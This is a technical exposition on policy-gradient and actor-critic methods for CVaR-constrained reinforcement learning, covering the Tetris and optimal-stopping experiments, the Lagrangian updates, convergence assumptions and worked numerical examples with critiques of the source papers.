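At $p = \varepsilon$, however, CVaR has a kink and no gradient, because its slope is 20 on the left and 0 on the right. Every $\eta$ from 0 to 1 minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at this point, so the gradient formula, which gives $(1-\eta)/\varepsilon$, can return any value from 0 to 20. The ten costs at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ also have more than one minimising $\eta$, which is why $\eta = 5$ and $\eta = 8$ gave different weights.

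Tamar, Glassner and Mannor suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to the total so that their assumptions hold, and report no difficulty with discrete rewards in their experiment. But if the noise's range is narrower than the gap between 0 and 1, the kink remains, because at $p = \varepsilon$ the quantile can still lie anywhere in what is left of the gap. This hardly matters for training, since a policy will seldom sit exactly on the kink. The flat stretch beyond it is a bigger problem, because the true gradient there is zero and gives no direction for improving the policy.

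### The Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested GCVaR on Tetris with the standard 10-by-20 board and seven pieces. They changed the scoring so that clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earns 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and stopped every game after 1,000 steps. Clearing four lines together therefore earns four times as many points as clearing them one by one, but the player has to let the pile grow first. They chose these rules to sharpen the conflict between a high average score and safe play, so the experiment shows that GCVaR responds to such a conflict but doesn't show how often one arises.

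Tamar and colleagues aimed to maximise the average score over the worst 5% of games, which is equivalent to minimising CVaR with the negative score as the cost. They compared the CVaR gradient with an ordinary policy gradient that used the average score as its baseline. Both methods started from the same policy, which had already been trained for several iterations with the ordinary gradient, and ran until they had roughly converged. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 1000$, the worst 50 games of each batch determined a CVaR update. The batch size was fixed, so the convergence theorem, which assumes growing batches, does not strictly cover these runs.

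On separate evaluation games, the CVaR-trained policy had a lower average score than the ordinary one but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. Tamar and colleagues plot both averages but don't state their values in the text. In a histogram of 10,000 games played with each final policy, the CVaR-trained policy has clearly fewer very low scores. In another run, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 200$, importance sampling, which draws bad games more often and corrects for the oversampling, more than doubled the speed of convergence.

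Each policy scored the possible moves by a weighted sum of hand-made board features and turned the scores into probabilities, so its weights were easy to inspect. The two policies' weights differed most on a feature that measures wells, which are columns of empty cells with filled cells on both sides. A player needs a deep well to clear four lines at once, but a deep well also raises the pile and with it the risk of losing early. Tamar and colleagues interpreted the difference as a sign that CVaR training suppresses moves that create deep wells.

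Neither policy used its current score to choose moves. An optimal policy for CVaR may need the score, since a player who has scored well can take risks that would be unwise after a poor start. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge this, but still obtained sensible play without it.

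## Updating the policy, the quantile and the penalty together

The Tetris player only had to achieve a low CVaR. In a constrained problem the agent also has to maximise reward, and nobody knows in advance how heavily to penalise the tail so that CVaR ends up at the limit. Chow and colleagues learn the penalty weight during training. They also replace GCVaR's batch quantile with a running estimate, which allows batches of constant size.

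### The Lagrangian and its gradients

Take the constraint in its Rockafellar–Uryasev form, $F(\theta,\eta) \le \ell$, and add the violation to the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\theta, \eta, \lambda) = -J(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(F(\theta,\eta) - \ell\big), \qquad F(\theta,\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big].$$

This function is the Lagrangian. The reward carries a minus sign because Chow and colleagues minimise an expected cost, so low values of $L$ are good. The task is now

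$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\; L(\theta,\eta,\lambda).$$

If $F$ is above the limit, a higher $\lambda$ raises $L$, so maximising over $\lambda$ increases the penalty. If $F$ is below the limit, maximising over $\lambda$ reduces the penalty, down to zero.

The logarithm identity of the ordinary policy gradient gives the gradient in $\theta$, and the other two follow directly:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(-R + \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}(C-\eta)^+\Big)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\Big],$$

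$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta} = \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\mathbb{P}(C \ge \eta)}{\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = F(\theta,\eta) - \ell.$$

For fixed $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the first line is an ordinary policy gradient with the modified reward $R - (\lambda/\varepsilon)(C-\eta)^+$. Each unit of cost above $\eta$ reduces the episode's reward by $\lambda/\varepsilon$. The $\eta$-gradient is $\lambda$ times the slope from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. When some trajectories have a cost of exactly $\eta$, the slope jumps there, and any value between the left and right slopes is valid. Chow and colleagues count those trajectories as above the threshold, which gives the left slope.

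GCVaR's gradient estimate is biased because it computes the quantile from the same batch. Here $\eta$ comes from earlier updates, not the current batch, so the batch average is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta L$ for any $N$. The running $\eta$ still gives a usable estimate with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, where GCVaR always returns zero. But the estimate is of the gradient at the current $\eta$, which matches the gradient of CVaR only once $\eta$ has reached VaR.

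### The algorithm, line by line

The inputs are an initial policy $\theta_0$, threshold $\eta_0$ and weight $\lambda_0$, and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$ on the weight. The step sizes at update $k$ are $\zeta_\eta(k)$, $\zeta_\theta(k)$ and $\zeta_\lambda(k)$.

1. Run $N$ trajectories with the policy $\theta_k$, and record the reward $R_j$, the cost $C_j$ and the score $g_j$ of each.
2. Update the threshold:
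$$\eta_{k+1} = \Pi_\eta\Big[\eta_k - \zeta_\eta(k)\,\lambda_k\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{j=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{C_j \ge \eta_k\}\Big)\Big].$$
3. Update the policy:
$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi_\theta\Big[\theta_k - \zeta_\theta(k)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N\Big(-R_j + \frac{\lambda_k}{\varepsilon}(C_j-\eta_k)^+\Big) g_j\Big].$$
4. Update the penalty weight:
$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Pi_\lambda\Big[\lambda_k + \zeta_\lambda(k)\Big(\eta_k - \ell + \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{j=1}^N (C_j-\eta_k)^+\Big)\Big].$$
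5. Repeat until the three variables settle. If $\lambda$ has settled at $\lambda_{\max}$, double the cap and continue. Otherwise return the result.

Each operator $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the nearest point in the permitted set when a step leaves it. The policy parameters stay in a bounded convex set, such as a large box. The threshold stays between $-c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest absolute cost of a single step, since no discounted total can lie outside that range. The weight stays between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The problem itself requires the lower bound of 0, since a negative weight would reward violations. The other bounds keep all three variables finite, which the convergence proof requires.

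The cap on $\lambda$ can stop the algorithm too early. If the cap is 100, for example, $\lambda$ may settle at 100 while CVaR is still above the limit, because the projection cancels every further increase. Step 5 doubles the cap for this reason. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the doubling never ends.

### One update on the ten costs

We reuse the batch of ten costs (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20) with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\ell = 10$, and assume that $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 3$.

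| Variable | Estimated gradient of $L$ | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$, penalty part | Scores of the trajectories that cost 4, 5, 8 and 20, with weights 1, 2, 5 and 17 | Pushes towards making these trajectories less probable |
| $\eta$ | $2\,(1 - 0.5/0.2) = -3$ | $\eta$ rises |
| $\lambda$ | $3 + 2.5/0.2 - 10 = 5.5$ | $\lambda$ rises |

The weights equal the excesses over $\eta$ because $\lambda/(\varepsilon N)$ happens to be 1. The penalty subtracts 10 from the reward of the trajectory with cost 4, and 20, 50 and 170 from the rewards of the other three penalized trajectories. The six lower-cost trajectories keep their full reward.

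The threshold rises because half the costs in the batch are 3 or more, and the tail should hold only a fifth of them. If later batches had the same costs, $\eta$ would climb to just above 5 and stop, with only the costs of 8 and 20 above it. This would lower $F$ from 15.5 to 14. So 1.5 of the measured violation of 5.5 comes from the threshold being too low, and the other 4 is the amount by which CVaR exceeds the limit.

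With a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ moves from 2 to 2.055. This increase depends heavily on one trajectory, whose cost of 20 contributes $17/(0.2 \times 10) = 8.5$ to the $\lambda$-gradient. If that trajectory's cost had been 3 or less, the gradient would have been $-3$ and $\lambda$ would have decreased.

Because the $\eta$-gradient contains the factor $\lambda$, $\eta$ stops moving when the constraint is slack and $\lambda$ has fallen to zero, even though the policy keeps changing. The outdated $\eta$ makes $F$ overstate CVaR, so the error is again on the cautious side. Updates to $\eta$ resume as soon as $\lambda$ is positive.

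### Three speeds

Chow and colleagues require step sizes that shrink, but at different rates. For each variable the steps must have an infinite sum, so that it can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. In addition,

$$\frac{\zeta_\theta(k)}{\zeta_\eta(k)} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\zeta_\lambda(k)}{\zeta_\theta(k)} \to 0.$$

The threshold $\eta$ moves fastest and the penalty weight slowest. The policy update follows the gradient of CVaR only if $\eta$ is close to VaR, and the weight should respond to a policy that has already adapted to the current penalty.

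Step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$ for $\eta$, $k^{-0.8}$ for $\theta$ and $k^{-1}$ for $\lambda$ meet all the conditions, but the separation between step sizes that the proof relies on develops slowly. The step for $\theta$ is still 25% of the step for $\eta$ after 1,000 updates, and 6% after a million.

The proof replaces the noisy updates by differential equations. When the steps are small, the noise of many batches averages out, and each variable follows a smooth path along its own gradient. The different speeds then let Chow and colleagues treat the variables in turn:

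- **Threshold.** Hold $\theta$ and $\lambda$ fixed. $L$ is convex in $\eta$, so moving downhill ends at a minimiser, which is VaR or another point on the same flat stretch. The slope can jump, so the proof uses a differential inclusion, an equation that allows a range of slopes at one point.
- **Policy.** Hold $\lambda$ fixed and keep $\eta$ at its minimiser. Away from the edges of the permitted set, $L$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$, so it keeps falling until the gradient is zero. A policy that starts close enough to a local minimum ends there.
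- **Penalty weight.** Let $L^*(\lambda)$ be the value of that local minimum. By the envelope theorem its derivative is $F - \ell$ at the minimum, so the $\lambda$-update climbs $L^*$ and stops at a local maximum.

The end point $(\theta^*, \eta^*, \lambda^*)$ is a local saddle point: no small change in $\theta$ and $\eta$ lowers $L$, and no change in $\lambda$ raises it. If $\lambda^*$ lies below its cap, then $F(\theta^*,\eta^*) \le \ell$, because otherwise $\lambda$ would still be rising. Also, $\lambda^*$ is zero unless $F$ equals $\ell$ exactly. For any nearby $\theta$ and $\eta$ that satisfy the constraint,

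$$-J(\theta) \;\ge\; -J(\theta) + \lambda^*\big(F(\theta,\eta)-\ell\big) \;\ge\; L(\theta^*,\eta^*,\lambda^*) = -J(\theta^*),$$

so no such policy earns more reward than $\theta^*$.

The theorem guarantees that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy of the constrained problem. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded episode length, action probabilities that vary smoothly with $\theta$, and strict feasibility, meaning that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. It gives no convergence rate. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) presented an earlier version of the algorithm, for a single cost, in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*. They knew of no convergence rates for schemes with several time scales, even for actor-critic methods without a risk term.

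### A version with one episode per update

*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* uses one episode per update and tracks four quantities, listed from fastest to slowest: the threshold $\eta$, a running average of CVaR, the policy and the penalty weight $\lambda$. After each episode, the running average moves a little towards $\eta + (C-\eta)^+/\varepsilon$, and the $\lambda$-update compares this average with $\ell$. A single high-cost episode therefore affects $\lambda$ much less than the cost of 20 did in the example above. The threshold update also omits the factor $\lambda$, so $\eta$ keeps following the policy when the penalty is zero. A second variant replaces the running estimates with growing batches and needs only two update speeds.

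Prashanth only sketches the convergence proof and reports no experiments. The printed policy update also seems to be wrong, because it multiplies each episode's score by a running average over past episodes instead of by that episode's own total cost. Good and bad episodes then get nearly the same multiplier, and since scores average to zero, the expected reward gradient almost vanishes. The gradient formula later in the paper uses the episode's own cost, so an implementation should follow that formula.

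### Where the convergence guarantee can fail

In their proof, Chow and colleagues treat the best threshold as a continuous function of the policy. But they assume finitely many states and bounded episodes, so the cost can take only finitely many values, and VaR jumps between them, as it does for collision counts. The jumps alone do little harm. For fixed $\lambda$, the policy minimises the lowest of several smooth functions, one for each threshold, and a minimum doesn't sit where two of these functions cross, because the kink there points upwards.

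The larger problem is that CVaR is flat beyond the kink. Suppose an agent makes one decision. The risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe action gives 0 for both, and the policy takes the risky action with probability $p$. As in the earlier example with a cost of 0 or 1, CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is $p/0.05$ until it reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the limit is $\ell = 0.5$, the best permitted policy has $p = 0.025$. The policy with $p = 0$ has a CVaR of 0, so the problem is strictly feasible.

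Suppose training starts at $p = 0.5$. The fast threshold update takes $\eta$ to 1. No trajectory has a cost above 1, so the penalty disappears from the policy gradient however large $\lambda$ is, and the reward term moves the policy towards $p = 1$. The violation remains at 0.5, so $\lambda$ climbs to its cap, the cap doubles, and this repeats forever. The last step of the proof needs $\lambda$ to settle below the cap, but the existence of a safe policy doesn't ensure this when the search is local.

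Updating the threshold slowly would have avoided this. If $\eta$ starts at 0 and hardly moves, every risky episode has an excess of 1. With $\lambda$ above 0.05, the penalty per risky episode exceeds the reward of 1, so $p$ falls. Once $p$ is below 0.05, VaR is 0, so the threshold is already correct.

### When the Lagrangian problem has the right value

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the minimum of $L$ is at most the value of $-J$ at the constrained optimum, because the penalty term is zero or negative for any policy that satisfies the constraint. The negative of this minimum is therefore an upper bound on the reward achievable under the constraint. Chow and colleagues don't claim that this bound is exact, and for CVaR it can be far off.

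In the one-decision example, the policy that minimises $L$ is either $p = 0$, with $L = -\lambda/2$, or $p = 1$, with $L = -1 + \lambda/2$. The smaller of these two values is highest at $\lambda = 1$, where both are $-0.5$. The optimal value of the Lagrangian problem thus corresponds to a reward of 0.5, while the best permitted policy earns 0.025.

A limit on the mean has no such gap. The constraint $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.025$ permits the same best policy, and at $\lambda = 1$ the Lagrangian is $-p + (p - 0.025) = -0.025$ for every $p$. The difference arises because, when the agent tosses a coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies, the mean reward and mean cost of the mixture are the averages of the two policies' means, but its CVaR is generally not the average of their CVaRs. If one policy always costs 0 and the other always costs 10, the mixture has a CVaR of 10 at $\varepsilon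 = 0.2$, because the worst fifth of the episodes all cost 10.

The CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the CVaRs of its components. For a fixed threshold, $F$ is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over all thresholds, so it is concave in the probabilities, but duality theory requires a convex constraint.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy. With $\eta$ fixed, the constraint becomes

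$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \le \varepsilon\,(\ell - \eta),$$

which is a limit on a mean. If the agent may mix policies and some policy meets this limit strictly, the Lagrangian problem in $\theta$ and $\lambda$ alone has exactly the value of the constrained problem for that $\eta$. It remains to try different thresholds and keep the one with the highest reward. In the example, $\eta = 0$ gives $p = 0.025$ with $\lambda = 0.05$, which is the true optimum.

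An exact method would search over $\eta$ in the outermost loop, while Chow and colleagues update it faster than the policy or the penalty. Their order takes much less computation, because the exact method needs a complete constrained training run for every value of $\eta$ it tries. If the policy is a neural network, each run may still end at a local optimum.

### Why the penalty weight oscillates

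The penalty weight $\lambda$ adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while $F$ is above the limit and is already higher than it needs to be when the policy reaches the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, and $\lambda$ falls while there is slack, until the policy violates the limit again.

The simplest case is a policy with one parameter $x$ whose expected reward and CVaR both equal $x$, with a CVaR limit of 10. The solution is $x = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds $0.1\,(1 - \lambda)$ to $x$ and $0.1\,(x - 10)$ to $\lambda$. Starting from $x = 12$ and $\lambda = 1$, the pair circles the solution. A full turn takes about 63 updates, and the distance from the solution grows by about 37% per turn. Shrinking the step size over time can stop this growth, but the pair still circles. Using a smaller step size for $\lambda$ doesn't help here either, because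 it only stretches the circle into an ellipse.

Curvature stops the oscillation. If extra risk brings less and less extra reward, the policy has a definite best response to each value of $\lambda$, and the circle turns into an inward spiral. With enough curvature and a slow enough $\lambda$, the overshoot disappears. Chow and colleagues' proof assumes this curvature when it treats the settled policy as a smoothly varying function of $\lambda$. In the one-decision example, however, the policy that minimises $L$ jumps from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$ as $\lambda$ passes 1, so even an exact minimiser would alternate between always and never taking the risk.

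Noise in the $\lambda$-gradient adds to the problem. The gradient divides the excess costs by $\varepsilon N$, so one extreme episode can reverse its sign, as in the batch of ten. Larger batches or a running average of CVaR reduce this noise, but the running average responds more slowly to real changes in the policy.

### The optimal-stopping experiment

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a buyer who must buy an item within 20 steps. The price starts at 1. At each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35, and each step of waiting costs 0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. The buyer minimises the expected total cost, and the CVaR of that cost at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ must stay below $\ell = 3$.

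The policy chooses between buying and waiting with probabilities that depend on 1,024 features of price and time. Chow and colleagues set $N$ to 500,000 trajectories, so about 25,000 lie in the tail once $\eta$ is close to VaR. The cap on $\lambda$ starts at 5,000. They evaluated each final policy on 10,000 trajectories. They also trained a policy under the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C \ge 3) \le 0.05$. That version has no $\eta$, and every trajectory that reaches the limit incurs the same penalty $\lambda$.

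| Training | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Chance constraint | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |

The CVaR constraint cut CVaR by 55% and raised the mean cost by 70%. Both constrained policies meet their limits, but they are too similar for the experiment to show a practical difference between the two constraints.

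CVaR ended at 2, well below the permitted 3, so the buyer incurred extra cost for more safety than the constraint required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and note that other constrained methods have the same problem. At a saddle point with slack in the constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy has to be a local optimum of the mean cost alone. The unconstrained run found a policy with a mean cost of 1.177, while the constrained policy's mean was 1.997, so either training converged to a very poor local optimum or it had not really converged.

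Chow and colleagues suggest using up the slack by combining the constrained and unconstrained policies, and justify this by the convexity of CVaR. CVaR is convex when costs are added, but choosing between policies at random mixes their cost distributions, and CVaR is concave under mixing. The suggestion still works because the mixture's CVaR changes continuously from 2 to 4.464, so some mixture meets the limit of 3 exactly. However, concavity means the buyer could use the unconstrained policy in at most 41% of episodes, which would lower the mean cost to 1.66 at best.

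The printed description of the task doesn't fit these results. Buying at price $c$ in step $k$ costs $2 + 0.95^k(c - 2)$, including the discounted waiting costs. The paper sets the amount paid to the larger of the current price and 5, so every total would be at least 3.08, and no policy could meet the limit of 3 or reach any of the means in the table. If the intended rule is the smaller of the two, buying at once costs exactly 1 with no risk, which is better than every result in the table. Either the paper also misprints another parameter, or all three trained policies missed the best action. Under this second rule, buying at a price of 2 costs exactly 2 at any step, which would explain why the constrained policies' costs cluster near 2. The table is therefore evidence that the algorithm can shorten the tail of the cost distribution, but not that it finds a good policy under the constraint.

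Chow and Ghavamzadeh report a milder trade-off on their version of the task. Their CVaR-constrained policy gradient raised the mean cost by 27%, from 0.878 to 1.113, and lowered CVaR by 16%, from 2.086 to 1.762. The share of trajectories at or above the limit fell from 5.8% to 1.2%.

In a second experiment, Chow and colleagues chose advertisements for simulated website visitors, using a simulator built from a large company's data. They aimed to maximise discounted clicks over 15 steps while keeping the average in the lower tail at 0.12 or more. The constraint raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126 and reduced the mean from 0.396 to 0.287. The tail averages fit the lowest 95% of visitors, which measures typical visitors rather than rare bad outcomes, although the stated formula implies the worst 5%. A single click is worth at least 0.75 after discounting, so a mean of 0.287 implies that more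 than 60% of visitors never click, and the worst 5% would average exactly zero.

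## Actor-critic methods that track accumulated cost

The policy-gradient algorithm updates only after whole trajectories have finished and gives every action in a trajectory the same weight. Chow and colleagues point out that this can make the gradient very noisy, especially when episodes are long. A critic would help, but one given only the environment's state can't predict the excess $(C-\eta)^+$, because a further cost adds to the excess only once the total has passed $\eta$. Their actor-critic algorithms therefore add one number to the state, the cost the agent can still incur before its total reaches $\eta$.

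### Why step-by-step CVaR gives a different answer

Applying CVaR at every step avoids the need to track accumulated cost, but it measures a different quantity from the CVaR of the total cost. At each step, the agent takes the CVaR of the sum of the next cost and the CVaR of all later costs, which gives a recursion on the ordinary state.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a plan has two steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of second-step outcomes cost 1 whatever happened in the first step, so the recursion gives 1 for the second step and 2 for the whole plan. The actual total is 2 in 4% of episodes and 1 in 32%, so its CVaR is $(0.04 \times 2 + 0.16 \times 1)/0.2 = 1.2$. A plan that costs exactly 0.75 at each step has a value of 1.5 under either calculation, so the recursion ranks it as better than the random plan, even though the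 random plan has the lower CVaR.

This kind of recursion is exact for the mean, because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note that most risk measures of a total lack this property. The recursion can still be a reasonable criterion in its own right, but it isn't the constraint we want to enforce here. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops the theory of this recursion and cites a result that only such recursive measures are time-consistent, meaning roughly that a plan that is safer after every possible first step is also safer at the start.

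A more careful recursion lets the tail fraction change from step to step. It is exact for a fixed policy. The CVaR of the total is the highest weighted average of the next states' CVaRs, over all ways of dividing the tail among those states. Several papers used the same recursion to find the best policy, but Hau and colleagues show with a small counterexample that this doesn't work. Their example can be restated in costs, with a constant added to keep them positive. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. One state costs 90. In the other, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114. The recursion returns 96, which no policy can achieve, because it picks the best action separately for each way of dividing the tail, while an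 agent has to commit to one policy. A finer grid of tail fractions doesn't help. Hau and colleagues add that methods that track the accumulated total avoid this problem.

### When the best action depends on past costs

The accumulated cost matters for the policy as well as the critic. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 6 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent can stop or take a job that earns a reward of 1 and costs 5. Let $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\ell = 7$.

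An agent that takes the job only after a first cost of 0 ends with a total cost of 5 or 6, so its CVaR is 6, and its expected reward is 0.5. An agent that reads only the current state has to take the job with the same probability $p$ whether the first cost was 0 or 6. Its total cost is 11 with probability $p/2$, which gives a CVaR of $6 + 12.5p$ for $p$ up to 0.4 and 11 beyond that. The CVaR limit therefore caps $p$, and so the expected reward, at 0.08. The best policy within the limit takes the job every time after a first cost of 0 and 8% of the time after a first cost of 6, and has an expected reward of 0.54.

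The agent doesn't need its full history to do this. Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) for the result that an optimal policy needs only the time step, the current state and the discounted cost so far. Chow and colleagues also say that such a policy can be deterministic. A deterministic policy is enough to minimise CVaR, but a constrained agent may have to randomise, as the 8% in the example shows.

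### The remaining allowance

Call the extra number the allowance, $b_t$. It starts at $\eta$ and falls with each cost:

$$b_0 = \eta, \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The remaining allowance is divided by $\gamma$ because discounting reduces the weight of later costs, so the same allowance covers more of them. For example, with $\gamma = 0.95$, an allowance of 3 and a cost of 0.1, the next allowance is $(3 - 0.1)/0.95 \approx 3.05$.

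When the episode ends after $T$ steps, the allowance is $b_T = (\eta - C)/\gamma^T$, which is negative if $C > \eta$. The agent then incurs a terminal penalty of $(\lambda/\varepsilon)(-b_T)^+$. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^T$, which gives $(\lambda/\varepsilon)(C-\eta)^+$, the penalty in the Lagrangian.

Let $W(s, b)$ be the expected discounted loss from state $s$ with allowance $b$, where the loss is minus the reward at each step plus the penalty at the end. It satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one:

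$$W(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-r + \gamma\, W\Big(s', \frac{b-c}{\gamma}\Big)\Big], \qquad W(\text{end}, b) = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}(-b)^+.$$

The whole Lagrangian is then

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = W(s_0,\eta) + \lambda(\eta - \ell).$$

For fixed $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the pair $(s,b)$, called the augmented state. In the two-step example with $\eta = 6$ and no discounting, a first cost of 0 leaves an allowance of 6, so the job, which costs 5, brings no penalty. A first cost of 6 leaves no allowance, so the job overshoots by 5 and brings a penalty of $25\lambda$. In that case the agent should take the job only if $\lambda$ is below 0.04. At exactly 0.04 it is indifferent, which allows the 8%.

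Adding the allowance to the state enlarges the state space. With finitely many states and bounded episodes, the allowance takes finitely many values for a given $\eta$, but there can be very many of them, and they all shift when $\eta$ changes. The critic therefore has to generalise between nearby allowances. The final $\eta$ also becomes part of the trained policy, because the agent needs a starting allowance whenever it runs. The trajectory-based algorithm uses $\eta$ only during training.

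### The two algorithms

Chow and colleagues use a linear critic, $\hat W(s,b) = v^\top \phi(s,b)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $v$ are the learned weights. Both of their algorithms do the following at every time step:

1. Draw an action from $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, b_t)$, observe $r_t$, $c_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and compute the new allowance $b_{t+1}$.
2. Compute the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's prediction and what it predicts one step later:
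$$\delta_t = -r_t + \gamma \hat W(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - \hat W(s_t,b_t).$$
At the end of the episode, the terminal penalty takes the place of the first two terms.
3. Update the critic: $v \leftarrow v + \zeta_v\, \delta_t\, \phi(s_t,b_t)$.
4. Update the policy:
$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi_\theta\Big[\theta - \frac{\zeta_\theta}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t,b_t)\Big].$$

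A positive $\delta_t$ means that things turned out worse than the critic predicted, so the action becomes less likely.

The algorithms differ in how they update $\eta$. The incremental one also does this at every time step, with a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). For a single number like $\eta$ this amounts to an ordinary finite difference. The critic already estimates the loss for any starting allowance, so the algorithm evaluates it slightly above and slightly below $\eta$:

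$$\eta \leftarrow \Pi_\eta\Big[\eta - \zeta_\eta\Big(\lambda + \frac{\hat W(s_0,\eta+\Delta) - \hat W(s_0,\eta-\Delta)}{2\Delta}\Big)\Big].$$

The semi-trajectory algorithm waits for the end of the episode and checks whether the allowance ran out:

$$\eta \leftarrow \Pi_\eta\Big[\eta - \zeta_\eta\,\lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\mathbf{1}\{b_T \le 0\}}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\eta$ rises by $19\,\zeta_\eta\lambda$ after an episode that uses up the allowance and falls by $\zeta_\eta\lambda$ after any other. Its expected change is zero when one episode in twenty uses up the allowance, which is the condition that defines VaR.

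These two updates estimate slightly different quantities, because changing $\eta$ changes the starting allowance, and a policy that reads the allowance may then act differently. Suppose the policy in the two-step example takes the job whenever its allowance is at least 5, and $\eta$ is currently 5. If the agent started from 4.9 instead of 5.1, it would turn the job down after a first cost of 0 and lose 0.5 in expected reward. The finite difference includes this loss, while the end-of-episode rule only counts how often the allowance runs out. When the policy ignores the allowance, $L$ is convex in $\eta$, and the earlier convergence argument used this to show that a quickly updated $\eta$ finds its best value. $L$ need not be convex in $\eta$ when the policy reads the allowance.

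Chow and Ghavamzadeh also describe a version with two critics, one for the reward and one for the excess divided by $\varepsilon$. Neither critic's values depend on the multiplier $\lambda$, which only scales the second temporal-difference error in the policy update and the gradient for $\eta$. Adding $\eta - \ell$ to the second critic's estimate at the start of the episode gives the gradient for $\lambda$, which is therefore available at every step. Chow and colleagues later advised against using two critics because the second approximation adds error and slows convergence. A single critic, however, has to relearn its terminal values each time $\lambda$ changes.

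### What the convergence theorem needs

The updates now run at four speeds, with the critic fastest, followed by $\eta$, the policy and $\lambda$. The ratio of each step size to the next faster one must go to zero. Step sizes of $k^{-0.55}$, $k^{-0.7}$, $k^{-0.85}$ and $k^{-1}$ satisfy this, though each ratio is still about 13% after a million updates.

Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. Besides the assumptions of the trajectory-based theorem, this result depends on two conditions that are hard to meet.

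One assumption is that the critic's Bellman residual, the largest gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, goes to zero. A linear critic converges to the best fit that its features allow, so some residual remains unless the features can represent the true $W$. $W$ is hard to fit because, at the end of an episode, it is flat for positive allowances and then rises by $\lambda/\varepsilon$ per unit of overshoot, or $20\lambda$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The error in $\hat W$ can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual, which is 20 times at $\gamma = 0.95$. The finite-difference version needs an even more accurate critic because it divides by $2\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, critic errors of 0.01 at the two points can change the slope by 0.1. The theorem therefore requires the residual to vanish faster than $\Delta$. It gives no guarantee about the policy's quality when the critic stays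 slightly wrong, as it usually does.

The other condition is that the algorithm learns from states sampled from the discounted occupation measure, which gives a state visited at step $t$ a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$. One can draw such a sample by running the policy, stopping after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keeping only the last state. At $\gamma = 0.95$, only 36% of these runs would reach the end of a 20-step episode, where the penalty is. An agent that follows its policy and learns from every step gives late steps more weight than the proof assumes.

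The printed update for $\lambda$ adds $\eta - \ell$ at every step and $(-b_T)^+/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ at the end. This is correct on average when states are sampled from the occupation measure. But if the agent runs a 20-step episode instead, the terminal state is one of 21 samples, and the excess $(-b_T)^+$ gets about 2.7 times the weight it should have relative to $\eta - \ell$. The multiplier then keeps rising after the policy has met the limit.

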